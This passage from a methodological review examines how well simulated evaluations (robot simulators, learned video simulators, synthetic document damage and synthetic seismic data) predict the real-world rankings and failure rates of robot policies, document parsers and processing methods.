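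This measure ignores how large the losses are. A policy whose score falls from 70% to 30% on the real arm and from 70% to 66% in the simulator can have identical damage ratings in both. REALM's good match on layout may also come partly from a correction to the test. Originally, the object to be grasped stayed in place and only the things around it changed, so a policy could succeed by repeating a memorized movement. The researchers changed the test to move the object itself.

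They suggest that simulators which reproduce the real failure pattern also rank policies better. That is plausible, but it rests on three simulators.

Light training in the simulator helped here too. With ten demonstrations per task, REALM's average rho rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and the average error in its damage ratings fell from 0.11 to 0.04. With twenty, the damage ratings agreed with reality less well than before any training, but a developer who looked only at the ranking would not have noticed, because the ranking remained reasonable. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorize the tasks and had stopped reacting to changes such as a reworded instruction.

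### The same policies again

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes, most of them generated by software, and tests policies that were not trained on its benchmark. For picking up objects, simulated success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 with results from 752 real trials in RoboArena. For opening and closing things such as drawers, the correlations were also positive, but there were fewer real trials and the uncertainty was larger.

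The simulated kitchens weren't modeled on the RoboArena labs, so the result concerns averages and can't show whether a policy fails on the same objects in both. The ranking from generated houses still carried over to the real labs, which is encouraging.

The results from PolaRiS, the comparison of three simulators and MolmoSpaces are less independent than they look, because all three include π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. These are successive versions from one developer, and the newest is usually the best by a clear margin. Ranking π0.5 above π0 is therefore easy, and three simulators that do so have passed much the same test. This gives less evidence that they can rank two unfamiliar policies of similar quality from different developers, which is the comparison a buyer would most want help with.

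Kim and colleagues also found that the gap between two policies can depend on how the instruction is worded. π0.5 was 14 percentage points ahead of π0 with some wordings of the instruction to pick up an object, but the gap was within one point with the wordings most common in the data used to train both. To tell which result applies, a buyer would need to know how the people in the building will phrase their requests.

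### Task success carried over and safety violations did not

A robot can put a cup on the shelf and knock over a glass on the way. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores task success and safety separately. Each simulated task has formal safety rules, such as never toppling or dropping an object. A program checks these rules at every step against the exact positions and contacts in the simulator.

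The comparison with a real arm used three policies and two tasks. In "Clutter" the robot fetches an object from among crowded tableware, and in "Cabinet" it opens a drawer while keeping its path clear. Each policy made 30 attempts in the usual scene and 30 in changed scenes, where the target had a new colour or the objects were in different places. This gives twelve pairs of simulated and real results, one for each combination of policy, task and scene type.

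Across these twelve pairs, the correlation was 0.91 for task success and 0.09 for safety violations. Overall success rates were 36% in simulation and 37% on the robot, but violations occurred in 13% of simulated attempts and 34% of real ones. This table gives the number of attempts with a violation, out of 30, with the simulated count first.

| Task and scene | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
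| Clutter, usual | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 0 and 17 | 0 and 20 | 0 and 16 |
| Cabinet, usual | 6 and 4 | 9 and 4 | 12 and 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | 4 and 19 | 6 and 14 | 9 and 4 |

In Clutter the simulator recorded no violations, so half of the pairs have the same simulated value and can't reveal any relation. The small size of the trial doesn't explain this, because seven policies made more than 5,000 simulated Clutter attempts in the main benchmark without a violation. On the real robot, more than half of the attempts in the changed scenes had one. Either simulated tableware is much harder to knock over than the real kind, or the program counts violations differently from the human observer.

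Clutter isn't the whole explanation, though. In the six Cabinet pairs alone, the correlation is 0.02. In the changed Cabinet scenes, the simulator ranks the policies in exactly the reverse of their real order.

One likely reason is that a robot can recover from a mistake in the task but not from a violation. If it misses a grasp, it can try again. In Kim and colleagues' simulated picking tests, π0.5 switched between gripping and letting go an average of 2.65 times before it succeeded. Small errors in the simulated scene therefore often make no difference to success. But if a cup falls over during the second try, that is a violation whatever happens afterwards. Whether it falls depends on friction, weight and about a centimetre of clearance, and the real scenes were only approximate copies of the simulated ones.

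The scoring also differed. A program with perfect information judged the simulated attempts, while the robot's operator judged the real ones by eye. This affects judgments of success too, but people usually agree more easily on whether a drawer is open than on whether the arm pushed something too hard.

A low violation count may also mean that a robot did very little. In the main benchmark, untrained policies seemed safe in about 80% of attempts, but in at least half of those they never touched a relevant object. If a policy hesitates more in the simulator than on the real table, it will commit fewer violations in the simulator even if the simulated physics is accurate.

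If the twelve pairs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the violation correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.6. This treatment overstates the evidence, because the same three policies recur across pairs. Leaving out a single pair can move the correlation to −0.2 or 0.2, so the data can't rule out a moderate relation. For task success, the interval runs from about 0.7 to nearly 1, so the difference between the two correlations is probably real.

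Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer but not how unsafe it is. That holds for their combined measure, the share of attempts that succeed without a violation, on which the policies rank the same way in all four settings. But this measure depends heavily on success. In the changed Clutter scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 27 of 30 real attempts, and 14 of those 27 included a violation. In simulation it succeeded 18 times with no violations. The simulator therefore gave no useful estimate of how much glassware the robot would break. Getting one would require measuring breakage on the robot, or correcting the simulated rate with some real trials, as a method called SureSim does.

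The simulator did show what kinds of accident are possible. GR00T knocked an object over while opening the drawer in simulation and did the same on the real arm. A developer can use a video of the simulated accident to improve the policy, even if such accidents happen more or less often in simulation than in reality.

### Simulators that generate video

Conventional simulators compute the motion of every object from physical laws, and they model rope, cloth and living tissue poorly. A learned video simulator is a video-generating model with no explicit physics. It takes recent images and the robot's next movements and predicts what the camera will see. The policy responds to the predicted image with another movement, and this repeats until the attempt is over. Somebody then has to watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

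In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained such models on recordings of a two-armed robot doing tasks such as routing a rope, packing a box and sweeping up a pile. They report a strong correlation between policies' performance in the generated video and on the real robot. The main difficulty is that small errors build up, because each predicted image becomes an input for the next prediction. They added noise to the earlier images during training to make the model less sensitive to its own errors, and it can run stably for more than ten minutes.

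*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* uses the same idea for a surgical robot. The researchers started each generated video from the first camera image of a real attempt, so each simulated attempt is paired with a real one. On practice-pad tasks such as picking up a needle and tying a knot, simulated success rates correlated strongly with real ones. A separate program judged the videos, and its scores agreed well with those of human judges. However, each policy made only ten real attempts per task, so one lucky success raises its real success rate on that task by ten percentage points.

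Jain and colleagues got worse results with Ctrl-World, a publicly downloadable video simulator. They used it to test the policies from the PolaRiS study and had people score the videos. When the robot touched an object, the model often hallucinated what happened next, which made some videos hard to score. The resulting ranking had an MMRV of 0.22, so some of the policies ranked in the wrong order performed very differently on the real robot.

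The results probably conflict because the two favourable studies trained a model on one robot doing a few tasks and then tested policies on the same kind of task, while Jain and colleagues used a ready-made model in several new scenes. A video model can only reproduce contacts that resemble those in its training recordings, and recordings made for teaching robots contain mostly successes. A model trained on few examples of a needle slipping may wrongly show the needle being caught. The surgical team deliberately included failed attempts, and a preliminary experiment suggested that these mattered.

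Automatic judges can distort the scores further. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, cite a test of thirteen judges built on vision-language models, in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Suppose a judge is right 77% of the time on both. A policy with a true success rate p then gets a measured rate of

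0.77p + 0.23(1 − p) = 0.23 + 0.54p

A policy that succeeds 90% of the time appears to succeed 72% of the time, while one that succeeds 50% of the time still appears to succeed 50% of the time. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 22. The order can change too if the judge mistakes one policy's failures for successes more often than another's.

### Images, contact or the policy's training

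Jain and colleagues argue that images are the most important part of a simulator to improve, and they tried to separate the effect of images from that of physics. When one policy saw real camera images but the arm followed movements computed in the simulator, its performance didn't drop. When it saw simulated images while a real arm carried out its movements, performance fell by about 25%.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. In the first case, a real gripper still touched real objects, so the simulator supplied only the arm's motion. In the second, the policy succeeded or failed with simulated objects, so any faults in simulated contact would have contributed to the 25% loss along with the images. The experiment shows that simulated arm motion is good enough for these tasks, but not how much the simulation of contact matters. It also used a single policy on three tasks, so it can't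 show whether simulated images change a ranking.

A second experiment supports the importance of images more directly. The researchers removed textures from the scenes or rendered them less faithfully, then gave the policies the usual short training on matching images. Agreement with the real robot was best with the most realistic images, but it was decent in every version, which suggests a limit to how much realism matters.

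The best evidence that simulated contact matters comes from simulators' failures. Habitat's images came from scans of the actual room, but its ranking was poor until Kadian and colleagues changed what happens when a robot hits a wall. ManiGuard's simulator predicted success well but accidents badly. It seems reasonable to put the effort into simulating whatever the score depends on. When the task is picking up a solid object in a tidy scene, the score depends mostly on whether the policy recognizes what it sees. For spills, collisions and anything soft, it depends on contact, so better-looking images won't help much.

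Adapting policies by briefly training them on simulated images has produced the largest measured gains in ranking robot arms, but it changes what is being tested. In Messick's terms, the unfamiliar look of simulated images is an irrelevant difficulty, which the training removes. The training may also remove a relevant difficulty, that of handling unfamiliar images in general. A robot in a new building will encounter unfamiliar lighting and furniture, and a policy that handles unfamiliar images badly will perform poorly there. Once every policy has been trained on simulated images, it is harder to tell from the test which of them have this weakness.

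The amount of training greatly affects how well simulator scores rank policies. Without any training, the PolaRiS scores were too unreliable to rank the policies. After 1,000 steps on other scenes, the scores ranked them well. After 50,000 steps on LIBERO's own tasks, nearly every policy scored above 90%. LIBERO's scenes are also less realistic, so training isn't the only difference, but the twenty-demonstration result in REALM also suggests that the amount of training matters.

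If a test maker adapts the policies, each should train on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps, and the demonstrations should come from scenes and tasks outside the test. The test maker should fix the amount of training before anyone sees the results of the real trials. Otherwise, the test maker is choosing the setting that gives the highest correlation, as Kadian and colleagues did with sliding and noise. Also publishing the scores from before this training would show which policies needed it most.

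A buyer often can't do any of this, because a company that sells access to a policy may not let customers retrain it. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that adaptation isn't always necessary, at least for picking up objects.

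## Do simulated scans stand in for real scans and photographs?

Testing a program that reads documents requires realistic images, but not the simulated physical contact that robot simulators get wrong. Software can quickly add stains, blur or a shadow to a clean page without changing the correct answer. If damaged copies of generated invoices were as hard to read as the accounting firm's real post, the firm could compare programs without scanning or transcribing any pages.

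The task is document parsing, which means turning a picture of a page into structured text: the words, the tables with their rows and columns, any formulas, and the order in which to read everything. Most tests of it use the scoring rules of OmniDocBench, a set of collected pages such as academic papers, books and financial reports. For text, a script counts the fewest single-character changes that would turn the program's output into the correct text, and divides by the length of the longer of the two. For tables it does much the same with a tree of rows and cells. For formulas it draws the program's version and matches the characters against the correct one. The overall score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the three:

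overall = [100 × (1 − text error) + formula score + table score] / 3

These rules treat all characters alike. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, which presents PureDocBench, gives an example of a model reading a shipping document's total of $426,370 as $420,370. The wrong digit barely changes the score, but it would put a $6,000 error in the firm's books.

### The same pages in three versions

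PureDocBench allows the most direct comparison of simulated and real damage. Each of its 1,475 generated pages comes in a clean version, a version with simulated damage, and a version captured by photograph or screenshot. The words are the same in all three, so a change in a model's score comes from the image. Across 58 models, scores were on average 3.34 points lower under simulated damage than on clean pages, and 11.61 points lower on the captured pages. The simulation therefore reproduced less than a third of the loss.

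The researchers ran their damage software at a "moderate" strength of 0.6, and a higher setting would probably have lowered the scores further. The software gave each page one of ten kinds of damage, including ageing, fax printing, ink bleed and the shadow of a book's binding. It wasn't meant to imitate the captured images, which are mostly phone photographs of printouts, photocopies and screens. One page might have a fax effect in the simulated version and a screen's flicker pattern in the captured one. The result therefore shows that this simulated set was much milder than these photographs, but not that software is unable to imitate a photograph.

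Two annotators found 83 captured images, mainly of very long pages, that were too poor for them to check the text reliably. Leaving these out raised the captured scores of 51 models by 2.32 points on average, about a fifth of the drop from their clean scores. This may overstate the effect of the poor images, because the clean scores still included those pages, and long pages could be harder in the clean version too.

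A different model scored highest on each version. The table shows the seven models with the best clean scores. "Specialists" are models built for reading documents, and "general" models also do many other things with images and text.

| Model | Type | Clean | Simulated damage | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | specialist | 87.16 | 79.40 | 69.08 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | general | 83.04 | 81.03 | 74.99 |
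| Claude Opus 5 | general | 82.99 | 72.94 | 75.27 |
| OvisOCR2 | specialist | 81.53 | 77.29 | 66.49 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | general | 80.45 | 78.86 | 73.59 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | general | 79.97 | 79.11 | 75.73 |
| WeVisDoc-4B | specialist | 79.59 | 77.99 | 69.14 |

The seven models form 21 pairs. Scores on clean and captured pages rank 9 pairs in the same order and 12 in opposite orders, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 12)/21, or −0.14. Scores on simulated and captured pages rank 12 pairs in the same order and 9 in opposite orders, so tau is +0.14. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 5 accounts for much of the disagreement between simulated and captured pages, because it lost 10.05 points to simulated damage but only 7.72 on the captured pages. Without it, tau with the captured pages is 0.47 for simulated pages and −0.20 for clean ones.

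The simulated pages were more useful for choosing a single model than these figures suggest. GLM-5.3-Flash, which led under simulated damage, scored only 0.74 points below the best model on captured pages. TeleOCR, which led on clean pages, scored 6.65 points below that model.

The ranking is fragile because some models lose far more than others on captured pages. The seven clean scores lie within 7.6 points of each other, while the losses range from 4.24 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 18.08 for TeleOCR. The interaction between model and setting is therefore larger than the differences between the models.

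Across all 58 models, Spearman's rho with the captured ranking is high, at 0.91 for the clean pages and 0.95 for the simulated ones. The weakest models raise these correlations, as Elm did in the invoice example, because clean scores in the full list run from 32.70 to 87.16. The figures for the top seven matter more to a buyer with a shortlist. Even in the full list, some ranks are surprising. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks 32nd on clean pages, 26th under simulated damage and 5th on captured pages, where it scores about two points higher than on the clean originals.

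Although the simulated damage was too mild, the losses it caused are more informative than the simulated scores. Apart from Claude Opus 5, the models in the table rank in nearly the same order by their loss under simulated damage as by their loss on captured pages. Of these models, TeleOCR lost the most both times, followed by OvisOCR2, and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost the least. Only GLM-5.3-Flash and WeVisDoc-4B switch places.

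One could estimate a model's score on captured pages by multiplying its simulated loss by 3.5, the ratio of the two average losses, and subtracting the result from its clean score. This puts the six models in the right order except for one swap between neighbours, but it predicts a score of about 48 for Claude Opus 5, whose true score is 75. The factor of 3.5 also comes from the captured pages, so a firm would need some real photographs first.

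There is less evidence on whether simulated and real scans cause the same errors. PureDocBench gives examples of errors that occurred in only one version of a page. Gemini 3.1 Pro read a growth figure of +11% as 112% under simulated uneven lighting, but read it correctly on the clean and captured pages. MinerU2.5-Pro dropped the word "Hazelnut" from a photograph of a creased menu but kept it in the other two versions. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such mismatches are. The pages and model outputs are public, so anyone could count the mismatches.

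Even the captured scores aren't field performance. The photographs are real, but a language model wrote the menu, and nobody ever ordered from it.

### Do specialists or general models cope better with damage?

On PureDocBench, general models lost less than specialists.

| Type of model | Loss under simulated damage | Loss on captured pages |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.84 | 9.30 |
| Specialist, single model | 4.14 | 12.99 |
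| Specialist, several stages | 5.17 | 14.23 |

The simulated damage gave the right order for the three groups, although it understated all of their losses.

*DocPTBench* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing 981 original OmniDocBench pages with "photographed" versions. Text and structure errors rose on the photographed versions by an average of 18 points out of 100 for general models and 25 for specialists. However, software generated 981 of the 1,381 "photographed" images, and the other 400 are real photographs of just 100 different pages. The reported scores combine both kinds, so the finding rests mostly on simulated photographs, and the scores can't show whether real ones give similar results.

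DocPTBench also shows how much the severity of simulated damage can vary between test makers. The specialist model MinerU2.5 had an error rate 26 points higher on DocPTBench's photographed English pages than on the originals, but its score fell only 6 points with PureDocBench's simulated damage. The pages and the scoring differ, and some of the DocPTBench images are real, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large. DocPTBench's images are often bent or tilted, and software that flattens the page removed most of the added errors. For DeepSeek-OCR, the English error rate was 13.4 on the originals, 54.4 on the photographed versions and 22.1 after flattening.

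Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Real5-OmniDocBench*. They re-created all 1,355 pages of a later version of OmniDocBench under five physical conditions: scanned, bent or crumpled, photographed from a screen, badly lit, and photographed at an angle. The documents themselves are collected, and the damage is physical but staged. The table gives overall scores for some of the 20 systems tested.

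| System | Scan | Bent | Screen | Lighting | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 (specialist) | 94.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| GLM-OCR (specialist) | 92.7 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 85.4 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro (specialist) | 92.1 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 (specialist) | 89.6 | 66.5 | 71.7 | 76.0 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (general) | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
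| Qwen3-VL-235B (general) | 89.4 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| Average of all 20 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 85.2 | 76.1 |

Results on flat scans from an office machine are a poor guide to results on photographs taken at an angle. DeepSeek-OCR 2 is slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on scans but 28 points behind it on angled photographs. A firm whose suppliers send both would need to know the share of each to choose between the two models.

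Cui and colleagues' claim that small specialists "consistently outperform" much larger general models under physical stress holds for PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, which comes first in all five conditions, but not for specialists as a group. Moving from scans to angled photographs lowered the average score of the twelve specialized vision-language models (models that take in both images and text) by 12.2 points, and that of the six general ones by 2.1. The results of the three benchmarks therefore agree for the average model of each type.

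The best specialist models are an exception because their developers worked on the problem. The first PaddleOCR-VL scored 14.6 points lower on angled photographs than on scans, and version 1.5 scored 1.8 points lower. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports that OvisOCR2 lost 15.04 points on PureDocBench's captured pages and its successor lost 7.84. A buyer therefore can't infer much from the type of model, and results for one version may not apply to the next.

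### A model that leads one benchmark and trails on another

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 averages 93.19 on Real5-OmniDocBench, the highest of the 20 systems, but scores 54.24 on PureDocBench's captured pages and ranks 39th of 58. The Baidu team that built Real5 also developed PaddleOCR-VL, so it might have chosen conditions that suit its model.

Damage can't be the main explanation, because PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 already ranks 44th on PureDocBench's clean pages, with a score of 64.46. It loses 10.22 points on the captured versions, slightly less than the average model. It has trouble with the pages themselves, especially running text. Its table score on clean pages is a respectable 82.70, but its text error is 43%. It also does much better on some kinds of page than others, scoring 86.11 on clean academic pages and 67.93 on clean educational ones.

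Other models change rank too. Eight specialist models appear in both benchmarks, and five of them score above 85 on Real5. Of the ten pairs among those five, seven are in the opposite order on PureDocBench's captured pages, and eight are on its clean pages. The rankings disagree even though both benchmarks used printers, phones and screens, so the choice of documents mattered more than physical capture.

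One explanation is that the PaddleOCR developers, who could test against OmniDocBench, improved their model mostly on the kinds of page it contains. In that case, Real5 overstates how well the model would read unfamiliar documents. The other explanation is that pages generated as web code confuse this model in some way that real certificates and invoices would not, in which case PureDocBench understates its ability. In Messick's terms, the first would be under-representation in Real5 and the second an irrelevant difficulty in PureDocBench. Testing the model on a few dozen real documents of the types in PureDocBench would help considerably in deciding between them.

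### A collapse that simulation only partly reproduced

*When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (Bondarenko and Nikitin, 2026) describes an accidental discovery of the effect of poor scans. The two entered a competition in which a system receives a PDF and a question, calculates a number from one passage, and names the block of text that contains that passage. The practice files were clean digital documents, but the final test files were low-resolution page images with "TESTING COPY" stamped diagonally across them. Their system gave the right answer and named the right block for 85.3% of the validation questions but only 13.58% of the test questions, and came 149th of 163.

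To find out whether the scans were the cause, they made simulated scans of the validation files. They reduced each page to a grey image at 72 dots per inch (close to the measured resolution of the test files), compressed it, and added the stamp and a running header. They then compared Tesseract, a classical text-recognition program that identifies characters from their shapes, with a vision-language model that transcribed each page. The table gives the percentage of correct numerical answers.

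| Files | Tesseract | Vision-language reader |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scans of validation files | 24.4 | 75.6 |
| Actual test files | 2.5 | 17.6 |

The system answered 82.5% correctly with the clean validation files. With the simulated scans, its accuracy collapsed when it used Tesseract but fell only modestly when it used the vision-language reader, which did very badly on the real files. Bondarenko and Nikitin write that Tesseract collapsed "exactly as on the real test", but its 24.4% on the simulated scans was almost ten times its 2.5% on the real test. The simulated scans overestimated accuracy with both readers.

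The simulated scans did show correctly which reader is better, though, and they reproduced one failure in detail. Each block of text began with a label such as "b06:", which the system had to copy into its answer. Tesseract misread these labels as strings such as "0%:" on the simulated scans, and it garbled the labels in the actual files too. A developer with only the simulated scans would have learned to replace Tesseract, but would then have expected a good result in the competition.

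Scan damage explains only part of the gap between the two rows. The test documents were eight pages long and had four times as many blocks. Their labels were also arbitrary codes, not a sequence in which a reader that has seen "b05:" can guess that a smudged label further down is "b06:". But Bondarenko and Nikitin found evidence that the actual scans were dirtier than the simulated ones. They measured the share of very common words, such as "the", in Tesseract's output, since these words disappear when the text is garbled. The median was 0.349 for the clean files, 0.237 for the simulated scans and 0.153 for the test files. By this rough measure, the simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop from the clean files to the test files.

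The test files were legible enough for the winning team to score 85%, while 22 teams scored 67.46%. A better reader would have helped, but the simulated scans didn't show that one was needed.

### Damage that looks right and damage that causes the right errors

Researchers have tested text recognition on artificial scans for more than thirty years, and they worried early on about whether the simulated damage was realistic. According to *A survey of modern optical character recognition techniques* (2014), Henry Baird distinguished explanatory defect models, which follow the physics of printing and scanning, from descriptive ones, which are only meant to produce images like the damaged ones people see. Most researchers find descriptive models more practical.

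Kanungo, in *Tapas Kanungo's Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Page*, lists papers from 1993 and 1994 that present a well-known descriptive model, developed with Robert Haralick and Ihsin Phillips. It flips pixels in a black-and-white image, and is likelier to flip those near the edge of a letter. For a black pixel at distance d from the nearest white one,

P(flip) = α₀ exp(−α d²) + η

where α₀ and α control how badly the edges fray and η adds a few random specks. White pixels follow a similar formula with their own settings. If α₀ and α are both 1 and η is 0, a black pixel at distance 1 turns white 37% of the time and one at distance 2 about 2% of the time, so the outline becomes ragged while thick strokes stay solid. A last step smooths the result by joining black pixels that are close together.

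Someone still has to choose the settings and check the result. In 2000 Kanungo and colleagues published a statistical method for this, based on whether the simulated damage looks the same as real damage. Suppose there are 100 scanned copies of the letter e and 100 artificially damaged ones. The method is to measure how much the two groups differ, pixel by pixel, then repeatedly shuffle all 200 letters into two random groups and measure again. If the original difference is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, the artificial letters don't match the scanned ones.

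This test can be too strict or too lenient, depending on the number of letters. With enough letters, it will detect a difference that would not affect any reading program, such as a slightly wrong shade of speckle. With few letters, a poor imitation may pass. The result also depends on how one measures the difference between two letters.

Li, Lopresti and colleagues (1996), in *Validation of image defect models for optical character recognition*, proposed a test based on what the simulated damage is for instead. They complained that people argued for the realism of defect models in an "ad hoc and informal way". They defined a defect model as valid if the recognition errors it causes are effectively indistinguishable from those that real scans cause, whether or not the pages look alike to a person.

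One way to compare errors is with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a program mistakes each character for every other character. *Validation of simulated OCR data sets*, a technical report from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposes comparing a matrix made from scanned text with one made from artificial text. This would expose a generator whose text causes the right number of errors but the wrong kinds. For example, if real scans make a program read 8 as 3 and artificial ones make it drop commas, the error rates could be equal, but only the real scans would corrupt the firm's postcodes.

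Random errors added to a text can do more damage than the same number of real recognition errors. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) compares a handwriting-recognition program's output on ancient Greek papyri with correct texts to which software added the same number of random errors. A classifier that identifies the type of document had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.861 on the error-free texts, 0.823 on the real output and 0.501 on the texts with random errors. Searches for exact words also worked better on the real output. The real errors probably cluster in damaged passages and leave many words whole, whereas random errors spoil words throughout the text.

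These errors were in text rather than images, but they are a reason to be cautious about simulated scans. The artificial damage was too harsh here and too mild in PureDocBench, so a firm can't assume that simulated tests generally overstate real performance.

In 1999, Hartley and Crumpton's *Quality of OCR for Degraded Text Images* compared ten old typed pages from the Los Alamos archive with artificially damaged copies. To make the copies, the researchers ran each page through a commercial recognition program, corrected the text by hand, printed it to a clean image, and added blur and white blobs. The copies looked reasonably like the originals, and the program marked a fairly similar number of words as doubtful in both. But the researchers had adjusted the blur and blobs informally until the results looked right across the pages, and they compared only how many words were doubtful, not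 which ones. A formula they fitted to predict doubtful words from broken and touching letters on the original pages also predicted poorly for the copies, which suggests that the copies produced similar totals for partly different reasons.

Researchers still use the appearance test. In *DDVR-Net* (2026), which concerns damaged Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur documents, experts with over 25 years of experience saw real and artificial page backgrounds in random order and judged 95% of the artificial ones historically plausible. The researchers had already filtered out the worst artificial backgrounds. Interpreting the 95% also requires knowing how often the same experts judge real backgrounds plausible.

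Few researchers today seem to check whether simulated scans cause the same recognition errors as real ones. Many damage pages with Augraphy, a software library that imitates faults of ink, paper and copying. *Synth-JDoc* (2026) uses it to make Japanese training pages "visually challenging", which is a reasonable aim for training. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026), a test set for many of the world's scripts, uses its own mixture of scanned paper textures, faded ink and slight tilts. It justifies the mixture on the grounds that such faults are common and that other researchers simulate them too. Those reasons support including each fault, but not the strength or frequency chosen for it, and they don't show that the simulated pages cause the same errors as real scans.

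How researchers use a scan-simulation library can matter as much as the library itself. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) tests whether language models can repair recognition errors in Hindi and Marathi. To produce the errors, the researchers drew each sentence as an image, applied one random effect from the Augraphy library, drew the clean text again on top, and ran Tesseract on the result. Redrawing keeps the letters clear, so blur or ink bleed mostly affects the background. A real scan blurs the letters themselves, so it may well produce different kinds of errors that need different repairs.

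In 2016, Ahmed, Malik and colleagues wrote in *A Generic Method for Automatic Ground Truth Generation of Camera-captured Documents* that it was "still debatable" whether damage models represent real data. To avoid the question, they photographed real pages and used software to match each photograph to its electronic original, which supplied the correct text for a million words. Tesseract was only 50% accurate on these words. If the firm has digital originals of some documents, it can use this method to get the exact text for real photographs without transcribing them.

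Comparing the recognition errors caused by simulated and real scans is more necessary and more difficult with newer text-recognition systems. Tesseract's errors are mostly wrong characters, which fit in a confusion matrix. A vision-language model may also leave out a paragraph or replace an unreadable word with a likely one, and these errors don't fit. Bondarenko and Nikitin's simulated scans caused a familiar kind of failure in Tesseract but had little effect on the vision-language model, so a simulation of scan damage that passes the test with one system may fail it with another. Anyone who relies on simulated scans would have to repeat the comparison for each new kind of system.

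### Layout, handwriting, stamps and long files

Even perfectly simulated damage can't make up for types of document missing from a test set. Across 53 models, the average score over the three versions of PureDocBench was 82.9 for academic pages and 42.0 for certificates. That 41-point difference is more than three times the average drop in score on captured pages. The leading model also changes with the type of page. GLM-5.3-Flash leads in five of the ten domains, including business and medicine, while TeleOCR leads in finance and technical documents. An accounting firm should therefore check how models score on pages like its own before considering how they handle blur.

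PureDocBench acknowledges that pages drawn by a web browser include little handwriting. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents, most of them real, including scanned forms filled in by hand. Each system had to fill in a list of requested fields, and its score combines the share of its values that were correct with the share of the correct values it found. The top version of LlamaExtract came first, but the researchers work for the company that sells it, so its lead deserves some caution. The differences between the other systems are more useful here.

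Claude Code with Opus 4.8, an agent that can write programs to inspect a file, scored 87.1 overall, and Qwen3.6 35B-A3B scored 87.3. On documents with handwriting, Claude Code scored 74.7 and Qwen scored 92.3. These documents differ from the rest in other ways, such as length, so handwriting alone may not explain the gap. Without them in the test set, Claude Code would have had the higher overall score.

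Length changes the order even more. PureDocBench scores one page at a time, and many real files are longer.

| System | Up to 10 pages | 11–50 pages | Over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 93.1 | 84.8 | 26.8 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 79.2 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 69.8 | 27.9 |

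A single-page test, however realistic its images are, can't show whether a system will leave out records in a long document. Qwen3.6 beats Claude Code on short documents but scores less than a third as much on long ones. Zhang and colleagues found that systems with low scores on long files mostly stopped early and left out whole records rather than misreading values. On tables with more than a thousand rows, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.5.

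Stamps have been studied less, though the competition files suggest that they can cause unusual errors. On 35 nearly empty pages with a watermark, Bondarenko and Nikitin's vision-language reader produced repetitive text, in some cases copying the watermark until it reached its output limit. Few people would expect this failure from a score based on misread characters. For the accounting firm, the important case is a "received" stamp across an invoice total. The reader has to recover the number underneath and keep the stamp's date out of the amount.

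A generator can fill some of these gaps. Zhang and colleagues made long lists by starting from a real filing, such as a register of a fund's holdings. They produced records in the same style and wrote code that printed them in the original layout over as many pages as they wanted. The firm could make 80-page supplier statements the same way. Handwritten corrections would be harder to generate, because the firm would have to imitate what people write, where they fit it on the page, and how they form their letters. Collecting a few hundred from last year's post would be simpler.

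## What do paired comparisons in other fields show?

The results for robots and documents could be specific to simulated physics or to paper documents. Researchers in several other fields have also scored the same methods on synthetic and real data, and their results can show which patterns recur.

### Seismic processing: higher scores in a different order

To look for oil and gas, crews send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes from rock layers. Software then cleans the recordings. *SPBENCH* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares neural networks on computer-generated and field recordings. Four of its tasks use both kinds of recording: removing random noise, filling gaps left by missing sensors, removing ground roll (a strong surface wave that hides the echoes), and separating recordings that overlap in time. The score is a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB), and an increase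 of 6 dB means roughly half as much leftover error.

The table gives their values of Kendall's tau. The other columns follow from their full results.

| Task | Methods | Tau | Median change, synthetic to field | Synthetic winner's field rank | Loss from choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10 | 0.73 | −1.4 dB | 1st | 0 |
| Missing sensors | 13 | 0.49 | −2.7 dB | 5th | 1.3 dB |
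| Ground roll | 10 | 0.38 | +0.4 dB | 6th | 1.4 dB |
| Overlapping recordings | 10 | 0.24 | +5.6 dB | 1st | 0 |

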